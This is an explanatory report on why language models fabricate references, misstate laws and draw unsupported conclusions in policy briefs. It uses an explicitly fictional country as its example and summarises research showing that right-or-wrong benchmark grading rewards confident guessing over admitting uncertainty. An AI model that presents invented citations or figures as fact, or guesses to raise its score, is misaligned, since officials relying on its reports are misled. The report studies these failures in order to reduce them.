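# Confident fabrication by language models in policy writing: false citations, invented law and unsupported conclusions

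## What fabrication looks like in policy writing and how models produce text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently on almost any subject, even those their training data barely covered. A policy brief written by a model may cite studies or statutes that do not exist, or make a recommendation that its own evidence does not support. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. They tend to reach finished documents because they look like the true statements around them.

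The paragraph below is an invented example. The country, Calvenia, does not exist, and neither do its laws, public bodies and publications.

> The Groundwater Act 2019 repealed the exemption for farm wells in Calvenia's Mining Code. Compliance remains poor, with 38 per cent of farm wells unlicensed. "Metering and Compliance in Small River Basins" (Aldane and Kosti, 2021) shows that water meters reduce over-pumping, and the Audit Office confirmed this in its 2020 report "Water Use in the Sarn Valley". The Farmers' Union accepted compulsory meters in its Annual Statement for 2022. Calvenia should therefore move well licensing from the provinces to a single national regulator by 2027.

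Suppose Calvenia existed and a civil servant there checked the paragraph line by line. No catalogue or journal index lists the study by Aldane and Kosti, so the brief contains a fabricated reference, meaning a citation to a work, law or judgment that does not exist. The Audit Office did report on the Sarn valley and found that meters reduced pumping, but in 2018 and under another title, so that citation is to a real source with wrong details. Sorting out the details takes the checker an hour, but the report still supports the claim.

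The Farmers' Union statement also exists, and its title and year are right. But in it the union rejected compulsory meters and asked for subsidies for farmers who install them by choice. This is a misattributed reference, a citation to a real source that does not contain the claim. It is harder to catch than a fabricated one because the link opens and the document looks like what the brief described, so somebody has to read it to find the error. The 38 per cent is a figure with no origin. The ministry has never counted farm wells, but the civil servant can establish that only by asking around until she is satisfied that no count exists.

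Finding the false relation between the laws takes legal work. The Groundwater Act and the Mining Code are both real in Calvenia, so a checker who only confirms that each law exists will miss the error. But the Act requires a licence for a well "unless the Mining Code provides otherwise", so the old exemption still stands, and the farmers whom the brief treats as offenders may be obeying the law. Verbs that relate one law to another have exact meanings. A law that repeals another ends its force. A law that implements another gives effect to it, as a regulation does for a statute or a statute for a treaty. A law that overrides another prevails only where the two conflict.

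The recommendation would be unsupported even if every earlier sentence were true, because evidence that meters reduce pumping has no bearing on whether provinces or a national body should issue licences. An unsupported conclusion is a finding or recommendation that does not follow from the evidence cited, even where that evidence is real.

Researchers classify these faults differently, which affects any comparison of their counts. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) separates wrong details, untraceable references and misattributed content. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats a reference as fake if no record of it exists or if any core field (title, authors, venue, year, identifier) conflicts with the record, with some tolerance for name formats and for preprints later published in a journal. Under that rule, the reference to the Audit Office report could count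 as fake, like the one to Aldane and Kosti. For court filings, Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* (2026) distinguishes fabricated authorities, misrepresented ones and false quotations, which can attach invented words to a real judgment. The two schemes for scholarly citations don't cover the false repeal or the stray "therefore", since neither fault is in a reference.

### How a model writes

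A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "The Groundwater Act 2019", a model might give "repealed" 30 per cent, "amended" 25 per cent and "requires" 10 per cent (invented numbers). If the software picks "repealed", the text doesn't show that "amended" was nearly as likely. The model then continues from "repealed", and the next tokens name something that the Act supposedly repealed.

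*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these errors to training, when a model is fitted to the distribution of language. It rejects the explanation that producing text one word at a time causes them, because human speakers do that too.

Language models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, and each correction adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The corpus carries no labels for true and false. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language summary of its research, points out that the model is given only examples of fluent language. In post-training, developers tune the model on sample answers, human preferences between answers and graded tasks. This stage turns a system that continues text into one that responds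 to requests, and it can also teach the model to decline a question.

A model's parametric memory is what it can reproduce from its weights alone, without looking anything up. The model may reproduce a passage word for word if the training corpus repeats it thousands of times, but may retain little more of a report that appeared once than an association between a topic and a surname. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the weights lack the right one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing this by asking the same question in about ten equivalent wordings. If some wording brings out the correct answer, the paper classes the error as a "semantic illusion", named after the mistake people make when they readily answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. If no wording does, and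 the model never expresses uncertainty, the paper classes the error as a "confabulation", which probably means that the information is absent or out of reach.

Retrieval means giving the model documents or search results to work from while it writes. If the correct title of the Audit Office report appears in that material, the model is far more likely to reproduce it in a citation. But the model still produces the final text by predicting tokens, and *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a bibliographic database may invent or corrupt data as it processes the results. A search also finds only documents it can access, so retrieval won't help the model cite Calvenia's official gazette if the gazette exists only on paper.

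### Why a reference is easy to imitate

Large pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave a bracket open. OpenAI explains that spelling and brackets follow consistent rules, so these errors become less common as models grow, but a rare, arbitrary fact such as a pet's birthday can't be predicted from any rule.

The form of a reference (surname, year, title, journal, volume, pages) repeats across an enormous number of reference lists, and some of the content is partly predictable too. A paper on water meters probably appeared in a journal about water, and its title might well include "basin" or "compliance". But the subject doesn't determine whether the paper is in volume 34 or 43, or whether Kosti wrote it. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) accordingly describes titles as the part of a real reference that models reproduce best, and volume numbers,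 page numbers and DOIs (the permanent codes that identify publications) as much less reliable.

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) names three kinds of mixed-up citation. "Author bricolage" combines plausible surnames from a field into a list that matches no paper, "venue laundering" attaches a respected outlet to a title it never published, and "title drift" closely paraphrases a real title. Each part of the citation looks right by itself and only the combination is wrong, so checking the formatting doesn't reveal the error. Shi and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a model recalls a paper approximately and gives it the wrong venue or year.

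Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that references to publications often recur in training data, and they see no statistical reason why pretraining should produce hallucinations about facts that recur. Hallucination should therefore be worst for obscure sources, and a brief on Calvenian groundwater would rely almost entirely on those.

### Doubt, and where it goes

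Calibration is the match between the probability a model gives its answers and how often those answers are right. Kalai and colleagues borrow the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain. The same test can be applied to the probabilities inside a model or to the confidence it expresses in words, and these two may not agree.

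A well-calibrated model can still print a false answer. If a model assigns probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent to three publication years, and those probabilities are exactly right, software that always prints the most likely year will be wrong 60 per cent of the time. The reader sees only the year, not its probability. Showing the probabilities would be of limited help, because a word sometimes has a low probability only because several synonyms would have worked equally well.

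A model can express doubt by abstaining or by hedging. To abstain is to decline to answer, for example with "I don't know". A hedge marks a statement as uncertain, with words such as "probably" or "I could not confirm this". In the Calvenian brief, an abstention would have read "I have no figure for unlicensed wells", and a hedge might have been "perhaps a third, though I know of no count". OpenAI sorts answers to factual questions into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, and ranks errors as worse than abstentions. Kim and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that the model states without expressing uncertainty, since a hedge at least warns the reader. A general notice that AI can make mistakes is hardly a hedge in this sense, because it attaches to no particular statement and the reader cannot tell from it whether the 38 per cent figure is doubtful.

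### Guesses, lies and copied errors

A guess here means an answer a model gives when nothing in its training or prompt settles the question. Kalai and colleagues compare it to a student's bluff in a written exam, and observe that bluffs are often overconfident and specific, such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would have been honest. A guessed figure such as "38 per cent" looks just as specific.

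A lie also requires a speaker who believes the statement is false and wants the listener to accept it. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that AI systems lack this intent and awareness. It is a separate, empirical question whether a model's internal state can register that a statement is false while the model produces it, but a model can guess without such a state.

When a model copies an error from its training data, a person made the mistake first. If a Calvenian law firm wrongly announced the repeal on its website and the model repeated the announcement, the model has reproduced its source accurately. Kalai and colleagues classify these errors as "garbage in, garbage out". A copied error and a guess may be identical in the finished brief, but a checker can trace the copied error to the firm's page and ask the firm to correct it, while a guess has no source to correct.

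"Hallucination" is the usual term for a plausible statement by a language model that is false or has no basis in its sources. Many people dislike the word. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), and notes the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" ascribe human characteristics to machines. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that "confabulation" does not imply that models perceive anything and carries less suggestion of malice, but concedes that the term is still borrowed from psychiatry. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) argues for "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. One advantage of this term is that it also covers a model's true sentences, which the same process produces. "Hallucination"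 survives mainly because papers, benchmarks and databases already use it. The word need not imply that models have experiences, and calling a reference "fabricated" need only mean that what it cites does not exist.

### What is particular to policy writing

NIST links fabrication especially to open-ended requests for long answers and to fields that demand specialist or contextual knowledge. A country brief usually involves both. Its facts are sparse and local. For example, the number of licensed wells in a province may appear only in one ministry document, written in a language with little text online, or it may appear nowhere. In *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, George (2026) worries most about obscure technical subjects, where independent verification is hardest.

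Laws also change after training ends. Kim and colleagues mention this cut-off date as one cause of missing knowledge, and a model's training data won't include a statute passed later. Amended statutes are a harder problem because the model has learned the old version, along with years of commentary on it. Without guessing, it may accurately reproduce commentary that was correct when it was written and still be wrong about the law in force.

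The conventions of policy writing also encourage fabrication. Policy briefs cite sources for their factual claims and end with firm recommendations, often with a deadline and a responsible body. A model trained on many briefs will tend to reproduce these features in any text that begins like one. An analyst who finds no study on Calvenian meters can call the ministry or cut the paragraph, but a model working from parametric memory cannot consult outside sources and is still likely to produce a reference where briefs usually have one. The "by 2027" in the example probably comes from the same pattern.

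The official who reads a policy brief commissioned it largely to avoid reading the sources. Shao suggests that fluent, authoritative prose invites shallow reading, but says its persuasive effect still needs testing. George writes that foreign ministries and aid agencies depend on the rapid synthesis of country reports in settings with little capacity to verify them, and that governments should stop treating citation checks as an optional last step. Several governments have already published documents that cite nonexistent research.

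Five kinds of evidence bear on how and how often this happens. Mathematical proofs can show that certain models must make some errors, but they rest on assumptions about facts and training data that a real brief meets only loosely. Researchers who study models' internals train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and sometimes alter those activations to see whether the answer changes. This can help distinguish information the model lacks from information it has but doesn't use, at least in models whose internals outsiders can access. Measuring error rates requires controlled tests in which the experimenter can establish the right answer, and the results apply only to the prompts, models and date tested. Audits of published documents measure the errors that authors and editors missed, but the auditor often cannot tell whether a model or a person produced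 a bad reference, since people were miscopying citations long before chatbots. The government and consultancy cases involve named documents and real consequences, but they are only the cases that somebody happened to check.

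## Theory: why training and grading favour a confident guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the fullest mathematical account of fabrication in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which *Nature* published seven months after the preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining pushes a model towards certain kinds of false statements even if the training text contains no errors, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing over abstaining. They support the claim about pretraining with theorems, but the claim about tests rests on simple arithmetic and an empirical premise about how companies develop models.

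### Generating true statements and recognising them

Suppose somebody hands a model a pile of statements about Calvenian wells. Half come from the training text and are true, and half are false ones picked at random. The model has to label each as valid or as an error. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement: it labels a statement valid if the probability is above some cut-off and an error if not. A model that writes mostly true statements must give true ones high probabilities and false ones low probabilities, so it would also label the pile well. It follows that where nothing in the training text allows a model to label the pile well, it will also write false statements. Kalai and colleagues call the labelling task "is it valid?", or IIV, and prove that

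err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of the pile that the model mislabels. V is the set of plausible valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. δ measures miscalibration on the statements to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off, 1/|E|. It is the difference between how often the training distribution produces one of these statements and how often the model does.

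The proof considers two kinds of mislabelled statement, false ones above the cut-off and true ones below it. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model generates any false statement above the cut-off with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much. This gives the factor of 2 for the false statements. The training distribution produces the true statements below the cut-off with some total frequency, and a calibrated model must produce statements below the cut-off about as often. Valid statements can account for only a little of that probability, since there are |V| of them and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must fall on errors.

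Birthdays that never appear in the training text show how tight the bound can be. This example uses a version of the theorem that treats each question separately. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information about a birthday gives every date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so it labels every date an error, including the true ones, which are half the examples. That makes err_iiv 1/2, and with δ at 0 the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

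In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound is useful only if δ is small. The argument that it is small rests on the cross-entropy loss, which pretraining minimises. For each training text, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that text. Suppose above-cut-off statements make up 60 per cent of the training text but only 50 per cent of what the model generates. The developer could then lower the loss by multiplying the probabilities of all above-cut-off statements by a number slightly above 1 and rescaling the rest. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss under this adjustment. Once training has settled at a minimum, the slope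 is zero, so δ is zero too.

This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training gets close to a minimum. Both assumptions seem reasonable for large models, and pretrained models pass related calibration tests, as GPT-4 did before its tuning.

A model can be calibrated in this sense without having learned anything. If it gave every possible text the same probability, its δ would be zero. Calibration is also not always desirable, because by the theorem a model that avoids errors on unlearnable facts must have a large δ. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-behaved model to be poorly calibrated after post-training, meaning that its answers no longer follow the frequencies of the training text. This is separate from whether the confidence it expresses in words is accurate.

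### The singleton rate

A second theorem gives an estimate of how much is unlearnable among "arbitrary facts", where the answer to one question gives no clue to the answer to any other. Somebody with access to the training data could compute this estimate from the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples that state a fact appearing only once in the data.

A corpus might contain ten statements about when wells received their licences: four about well A, four about well B, one about well C and one about well D. Two of the ten statements are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20 per cent, even though half of the wells appear only once.

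The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 per cent of the insects in a naturalist's net belong to species she has caught only once, she should expect about a 20 per cent chance that the next insect belongs to a species she has never caught. Similarly, singletons in a corpus indicate how many questions will concern facts that the corpus lacks. The theorem's unavoidable errors fall on those missing facts. The model may well remember the date for well C, even though it appears only once.

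For N training examples, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99 per cent

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The 2 above it counts the valid responses, which are the right answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for chance in the sample. Take a singleton rate of 20 per cent, 364 wrong answers per fact and 100 million examples. The second term is 0.0055 and the third is 0.0146, so the model must be wrong on at least 18.0 per cent of questions, less δ. Corpus size makes a great difference:

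| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Lower bound, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none (the formula gives −71%) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 18.9% |

This is Theorem 2 in the preprint and Theorem 3 in the Methods section of the *Nature* paper, with the same constants in both. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* derives the constants. The exact term is 6 ln(3N/γ), where γ is the permitted chance of failure. With γ at 1 per cent, the constant part is 34.2, which the proof rounds up to 35.

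With these figures, the bound is below zero when there are fewer than about 330,000 examples. This matters for policy writing because anyone who applies the theorem to a narrow field must count only that field's examples. Calvenian well licensing might have a few hundred, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing, though a model would probably do very badly.

For large corpora, the bound means that a calibrated model's error rate can't be much lower than the singleton rate, and Kalai and colleagues show that it needn't be much higher. They describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen. On an unseen question, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1 per cent. They add that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship between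 the singleton rate and errors.

The 18 per cent applies when questions come in the same proportions as in the training text. A civil servant who asks only about Calvenia, which that text rarely covers, should expect more errors. Longer responses are also more likely to count as errors, because the theorem counts a response as an error if it contains even one falsehood. If each claim in a brief had an independent 18 per cent chance of being false, a brief with ten claims would contain at least one falsehood 86 per cent of the time.

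### How far laws and citations fit the theorem

The proof depends on the answers being random. A model's training cannot depend on an answer it never saw, so the supplement treats that answer as if it were drawn at random after training. The model then does no better than a coin toss, however it labels the candidates.

The titles, numbering and layout of Acts follow patterns. An Act about groundwater will probably have "water" in its title, definitions tend to come early in a statute and penalties late, and many countries number their Acts in order within each year. A model that had never seen the Groundwater Act could perhaps narrow the location of its definitions to four possible sections. With only three wrong answers per question, the second term of the bound rises to 2/3, which more than cancels a singleton rate of 20 per cent. The theorem is then uninformative, but a model that chose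 at random among the four sections would still be wrong three times in four. The patterns probably also make its wrong guesses harder to spot.

Some legal facts fit much better, such as the fee for a licence, the date a regulation took effect or the number of a ministerial order. Many of these will also be singletons. The *Nature* paper gives town meeting notes as an example of a source that nobody repeats, and provincial by-laws seem similar. A major national statute appears in judgments, commentary and news reports, so its name and main provisions should have a low singleton rate.

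The theorem also assumes that what is true stays true, but laws change after training ends. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the training data to raise error rates above their bounds, and outdated law should have the same effect.

Questions about how laws relate have few possible answers, since one Act either repeals another or it doesn't. For questions with C options, one correct answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate lower bound on the error rate, err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt, where opt is the lowest mislabelling rate that any model of a given design could reach. They illustrate it with the trigram model, a standard design of the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model predicts from "out of" alone, so it can't tell whether "her mind"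 or "his mind" should follow. It is wrong at least half the time on this pair, however much text it trains on. Modern models handle these sentences easily, but whether they fail in a comparable way on "unless the Mining Code provides otherwise" would have to be tested.

References recur in training data, as Kalai and Vempala noted, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models are notorious for fabricating them. This doesn't contradict the singleton theorem, the best-known result in their paper, because the theorem gives only a lower bound on errors. But it does mean that the theorem fails to explain fabricated citations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the fault lies in how the network represents its training data, since a network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

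A better model design can remove an error of representation. In the preprint's experiments, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. But reasoning cannot recover a licence fee that the training text never mentioned. In the Calvenian brief, the theorem plausibly explains the invented 38 per cent. It is a weaker explanation for the fictional study by Aldane and Kosti, unless the model was trying to recall a real source nearly as obscure.

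### Why guessing wins under ordinary grading

Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" wherever pretraining left a gap. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests are scored discourages this.

Suppose a test asks which section of the Groundwater Act requires a licence, and the model's best guess, section 14, has a 30 per cent chance of being right. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 30 points and gives about 70 wrong answers, while one that always abstains scores 0. Under this grading, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, even if its chance of being right is only 3 per cent. The same is true for a model with access to search whenever its search finds nothing conclusive.

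A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points and the answer has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call this threshold t. Turned round, the penalty that produces a given threshold is L = t/(1 − t). With abstention at 0 points, the average score for a guess is:

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Guess, if 30% sure | Guess, if 80% sure |
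|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. Its own formula gives 3, the figure in *Nature*.)

The model that is 30 per cent sure of section 14 will score better on average by not answering if a wrong answer loses more than three-sevenths of a point. Examiners have long used such penalties to discourage guessing. India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

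### What the benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks, from four leaderboards, score an answer of "I don't know", and found that nine give it no credit. Those nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, SWE-bench, which tests repairs to software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" may well score below a partly invented answer. Several of the benchmarks use language models as graders, which sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

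The survey is small and dates from the middle of 2025. It selects prominent tests, which suits its argument because those are the ones developers put in their announcements. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results on several of them, and OpenAI has published results on many of the same ones. There are tests made specifically to measure hallucination, but Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that they "have struggled to gain traction".

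The preprint contrasts this with a simpler fault, the habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A developer can fix that habit with one dedicated test because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other benchmarks, whereas learning to abstain lowers them on nearly every one.

The effect appears in two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran the test once with the questions unchanged and once with an added instruction that errors carry no penalty, so the model should always make its best guess.

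| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Questions as they stand: right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| no answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Told to guess: right | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| wrong | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| no answer | 1.5% | 0.4% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than the newer model on the ordinary test, but it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. OpenAI's earlier figures, which Kalai and colleagues quote in their plain-language summary, differ by several points but show the same pattern. In those figures, o4-mini was right 24 per cent of the time and wrong 75 per cent, while the newer model was right 22 per cent of the time and wrong 26 per cent.

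The instruction to guess reverses the order. With it, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell by about 62 percentage points and its correct answers rose by about 6, so fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right. This suggests the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. Even without the instruction, though, fewer than half of the answers it gave were right.

### Telling the model what an error costs

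If a model isn't told how errors will be penalised, it has to guess how cautious to be. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, in which the test question includes the scoring rule for errors and abstentions. For example, a question might end with "an error loses 3 points, and 'I don't know' scores 0". A good model would then guess freely when errors aren't penalised and be more cautious when they are. An auditor could check this by varying the penalty and measuring the model's accuracy and abstentions.

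They tested the idea in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again with the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They wanted to see whether the choice of scoring would lead a developer to adopt or reject a technique that reduces hallucination, in this case a consistency check. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains.

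The table gives results for the questions with no rubric added. The shares of wrong answers are approximate because they come from subtracting one published score from another.

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
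| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject it. In most of the remaining errors, the model gave the same wrong answer twice or failed to detect that its answers disagreed. If a model had learned from a law firm's website that a law was repealed when it wasn't, it would repeat the error and pass the check every time.

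With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 went from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.46 to 0.55. At zero penalty, the gains were only 1 or 2 points and came from a different procedure. The rubric there forbids abstention, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of withholding both. The finding that open rubrics remove the loss of accuracy therefore depends partly on this change in procedure.

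Stating the penalty in the question also helped. With no check and a penalty of 1 point per error, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so a model that refused every question would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model chose to give were right, although it had been told to answer only if it was more than 75 per cent sure. Telling a model to cite only what it is sure of will probably remove some fabrications from a brief but leave many in place.

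Kalai and colleagues note that they used default settings without tuning and didn't design the study to rank the four models. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) criticises the original SimpleQA question set for near-duplicates, a skew towards certain topics and noisy results, and offers a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. These faults matter less here than in a ranking, because each model answers the same questions with and without the check. But each SimpleQA question tests a single fact, while a brief makes claims that depend on one another and can be hedged. The grades of right, wrong and abstained don't cover a hedged answer such as "I would guess section 14". Ordinary users also rarely state a penalty, which is one reason Kalai and colleagues give for keeping some tests without a rubric.

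### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Several researchers have argued that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents several related proofs of this, drawing on earlier work by Xu and colleagues.

One proof that every model must make errors uses diagonalisation. Suppose we number all possible models and all possible questions, and define the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model is then wrong at least once. Mohsin and colleagues also claim that every model makes infinitely many errors, but their formula for matching questions to models, k mod (k + 1), always equals k, so it still guarantees only one error per model. A sequence that returned to every model infinitely often would repair the proof.

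Their other arguments are closer to practice. No program can decide, for every computer program, whether that program will eventually stop, so a model that must answer yes or no will be wrong on infinitely many such questions. A model of finite size also can't store an unlimited number of facts that follow no pattern, such as dates and numerical constants. This last argument resembles the singleton argument, except that the limit is the model's capacity rather than its training data.

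Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It can answer stored questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations, such as 3 + 8. It responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, and it is trivial to build. The proofs don't rule it out because they count an abstention as a failure or don't allow one. The diagonal construction treats "I don't know" as a response that differs from the truth. Mohsin and colleagues accept that a model could refuse an undecidable question, but regard refusal as a failure of completeness.

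So the two sides define "hallucination" differently. Every model must hallucinate if the word covers any failure to give the correct answer. But most discussions of fabricated sources use it to mean a false statement, which a model can avoid by abstaining often enough. This second meaning is the useful one for a policy brief, where an invented figure is worse than a missing one because it can end up in legislation. The diagonal proof also doesn't show whether the unavoidable errors would affect any question a ministry might ask.

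The calibration theorem is also consistent with the abstaining model. Suppose the training text answers 90 per cent of questions about wells and declines the other 10 per cent. A model that declines all of them abstains 100 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent in the text, so δ is 0.9 and the lower bound on its error rate falls below zero. On this account, errors are unavoidable only for a model that matches the frequencies of its training text, and post-training can move a model away from those frequencies.

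Knowing when to abstain may be easier than answering accurately. In their plain-language summary, Kalai and colleagues note that a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A model's knowledge of Calvenian law is probably partial in the same way, covering a few statutes and some commentary, with no clear boundary between what it knows and what it doesn't.

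### The price of never being wrong

The database with a calculator would be useless for drafting. The preprint summarises work by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that formalises this problem. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A model that only repeats sentences from an error-free corpus makes no errors, but it cannot write about a new bill.

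A model can avoid this by abstaining when a question has one answer. A brief is harder, because it has to combine facts in ways that no earlier text has, and the drafter wants all the relevant considerations, including unusual ones. A model tuned to write only what it can support would presumably produce shorter and more conventional briefs. The theorems don't establish how large this trade-off is for real models, since they deal with idealised languages and learners. Retrieval ought to reduce it by giving the model supported material to combine.

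### Does benchmark scoring drive post-training?

The weakest part of this account is the assumption that benchmark scores shape training strongly enough to matter. It is beyond dispute that guessing beats abstaining under right-or-wrong scoring, and that such scoring is common among well-known benchmarks, but these facts alone don't establish why models fabricate. Kalai and colleagues assert that developers effectively optimise for scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, since the industry announces new models with tables of benchmark results, but they give no direct evidence for it. Their experiment with four models involved no training. It shows which technique a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject, but not that any developer chooses that way.

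Some of their own numbers are evidence against this explanation. GPT-5-mini declined 63 per cent of the SimpleQA questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third, while the leading benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank declining to answer above giving a wrong answer, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a net score that subtracts errors from correct answers. Developers can evidently train for restraint when they want to, though this lowers accuracy somewhat. Leaderboard pressure is therefore one consideration among several, and its strength probably varies from company to company.

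Three of the four authors were at OpenAI when they wrote the preprint. A company that trains models can choose its own internal rewards without waiting for public leaderboards to change. The paper's emphasis on leaderboards makes fabrication look more like a collective problem of the field than a decision by each developer, though it could be both.

Post-training can also produce confident errors in other ways. Human raters may prefer answers that sound sure. The preprint cites a finding by Gekhman and colleagues that tuning a model on facts new to it can at first lower its hallucination rate and later raise it, an effect unrelated to how abstentions are scored. Post-training can also reduce some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories copied from the web. To separate these effects, researchers would have to post-train two copies of one pretrained model, differing only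 in whether wrong answers lose points, and count the fabrications in each copy's output.

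## Inside the model: how a familiar name leads to a false reference

A model can abstain at the right moments only if it has some internal way to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model declines to answer by default, but answers when it recognises the name in the question. However, a model can recognise a researcher's name without having retained any of her papers, and it may then give a false answer.

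Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe the mechanism in terms of features, which are patterns of internal activity that go with recognisable concepts, such as Texas or a rhyme. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the team trained a substitute network that approximately reproduces the model's activity with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened which others. The resulting diagram describes the substitute, so they tested it on Claude itself by strengthening or weakening features and checking whether the reply changed as they expected from the diagram.

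### Refusal by default

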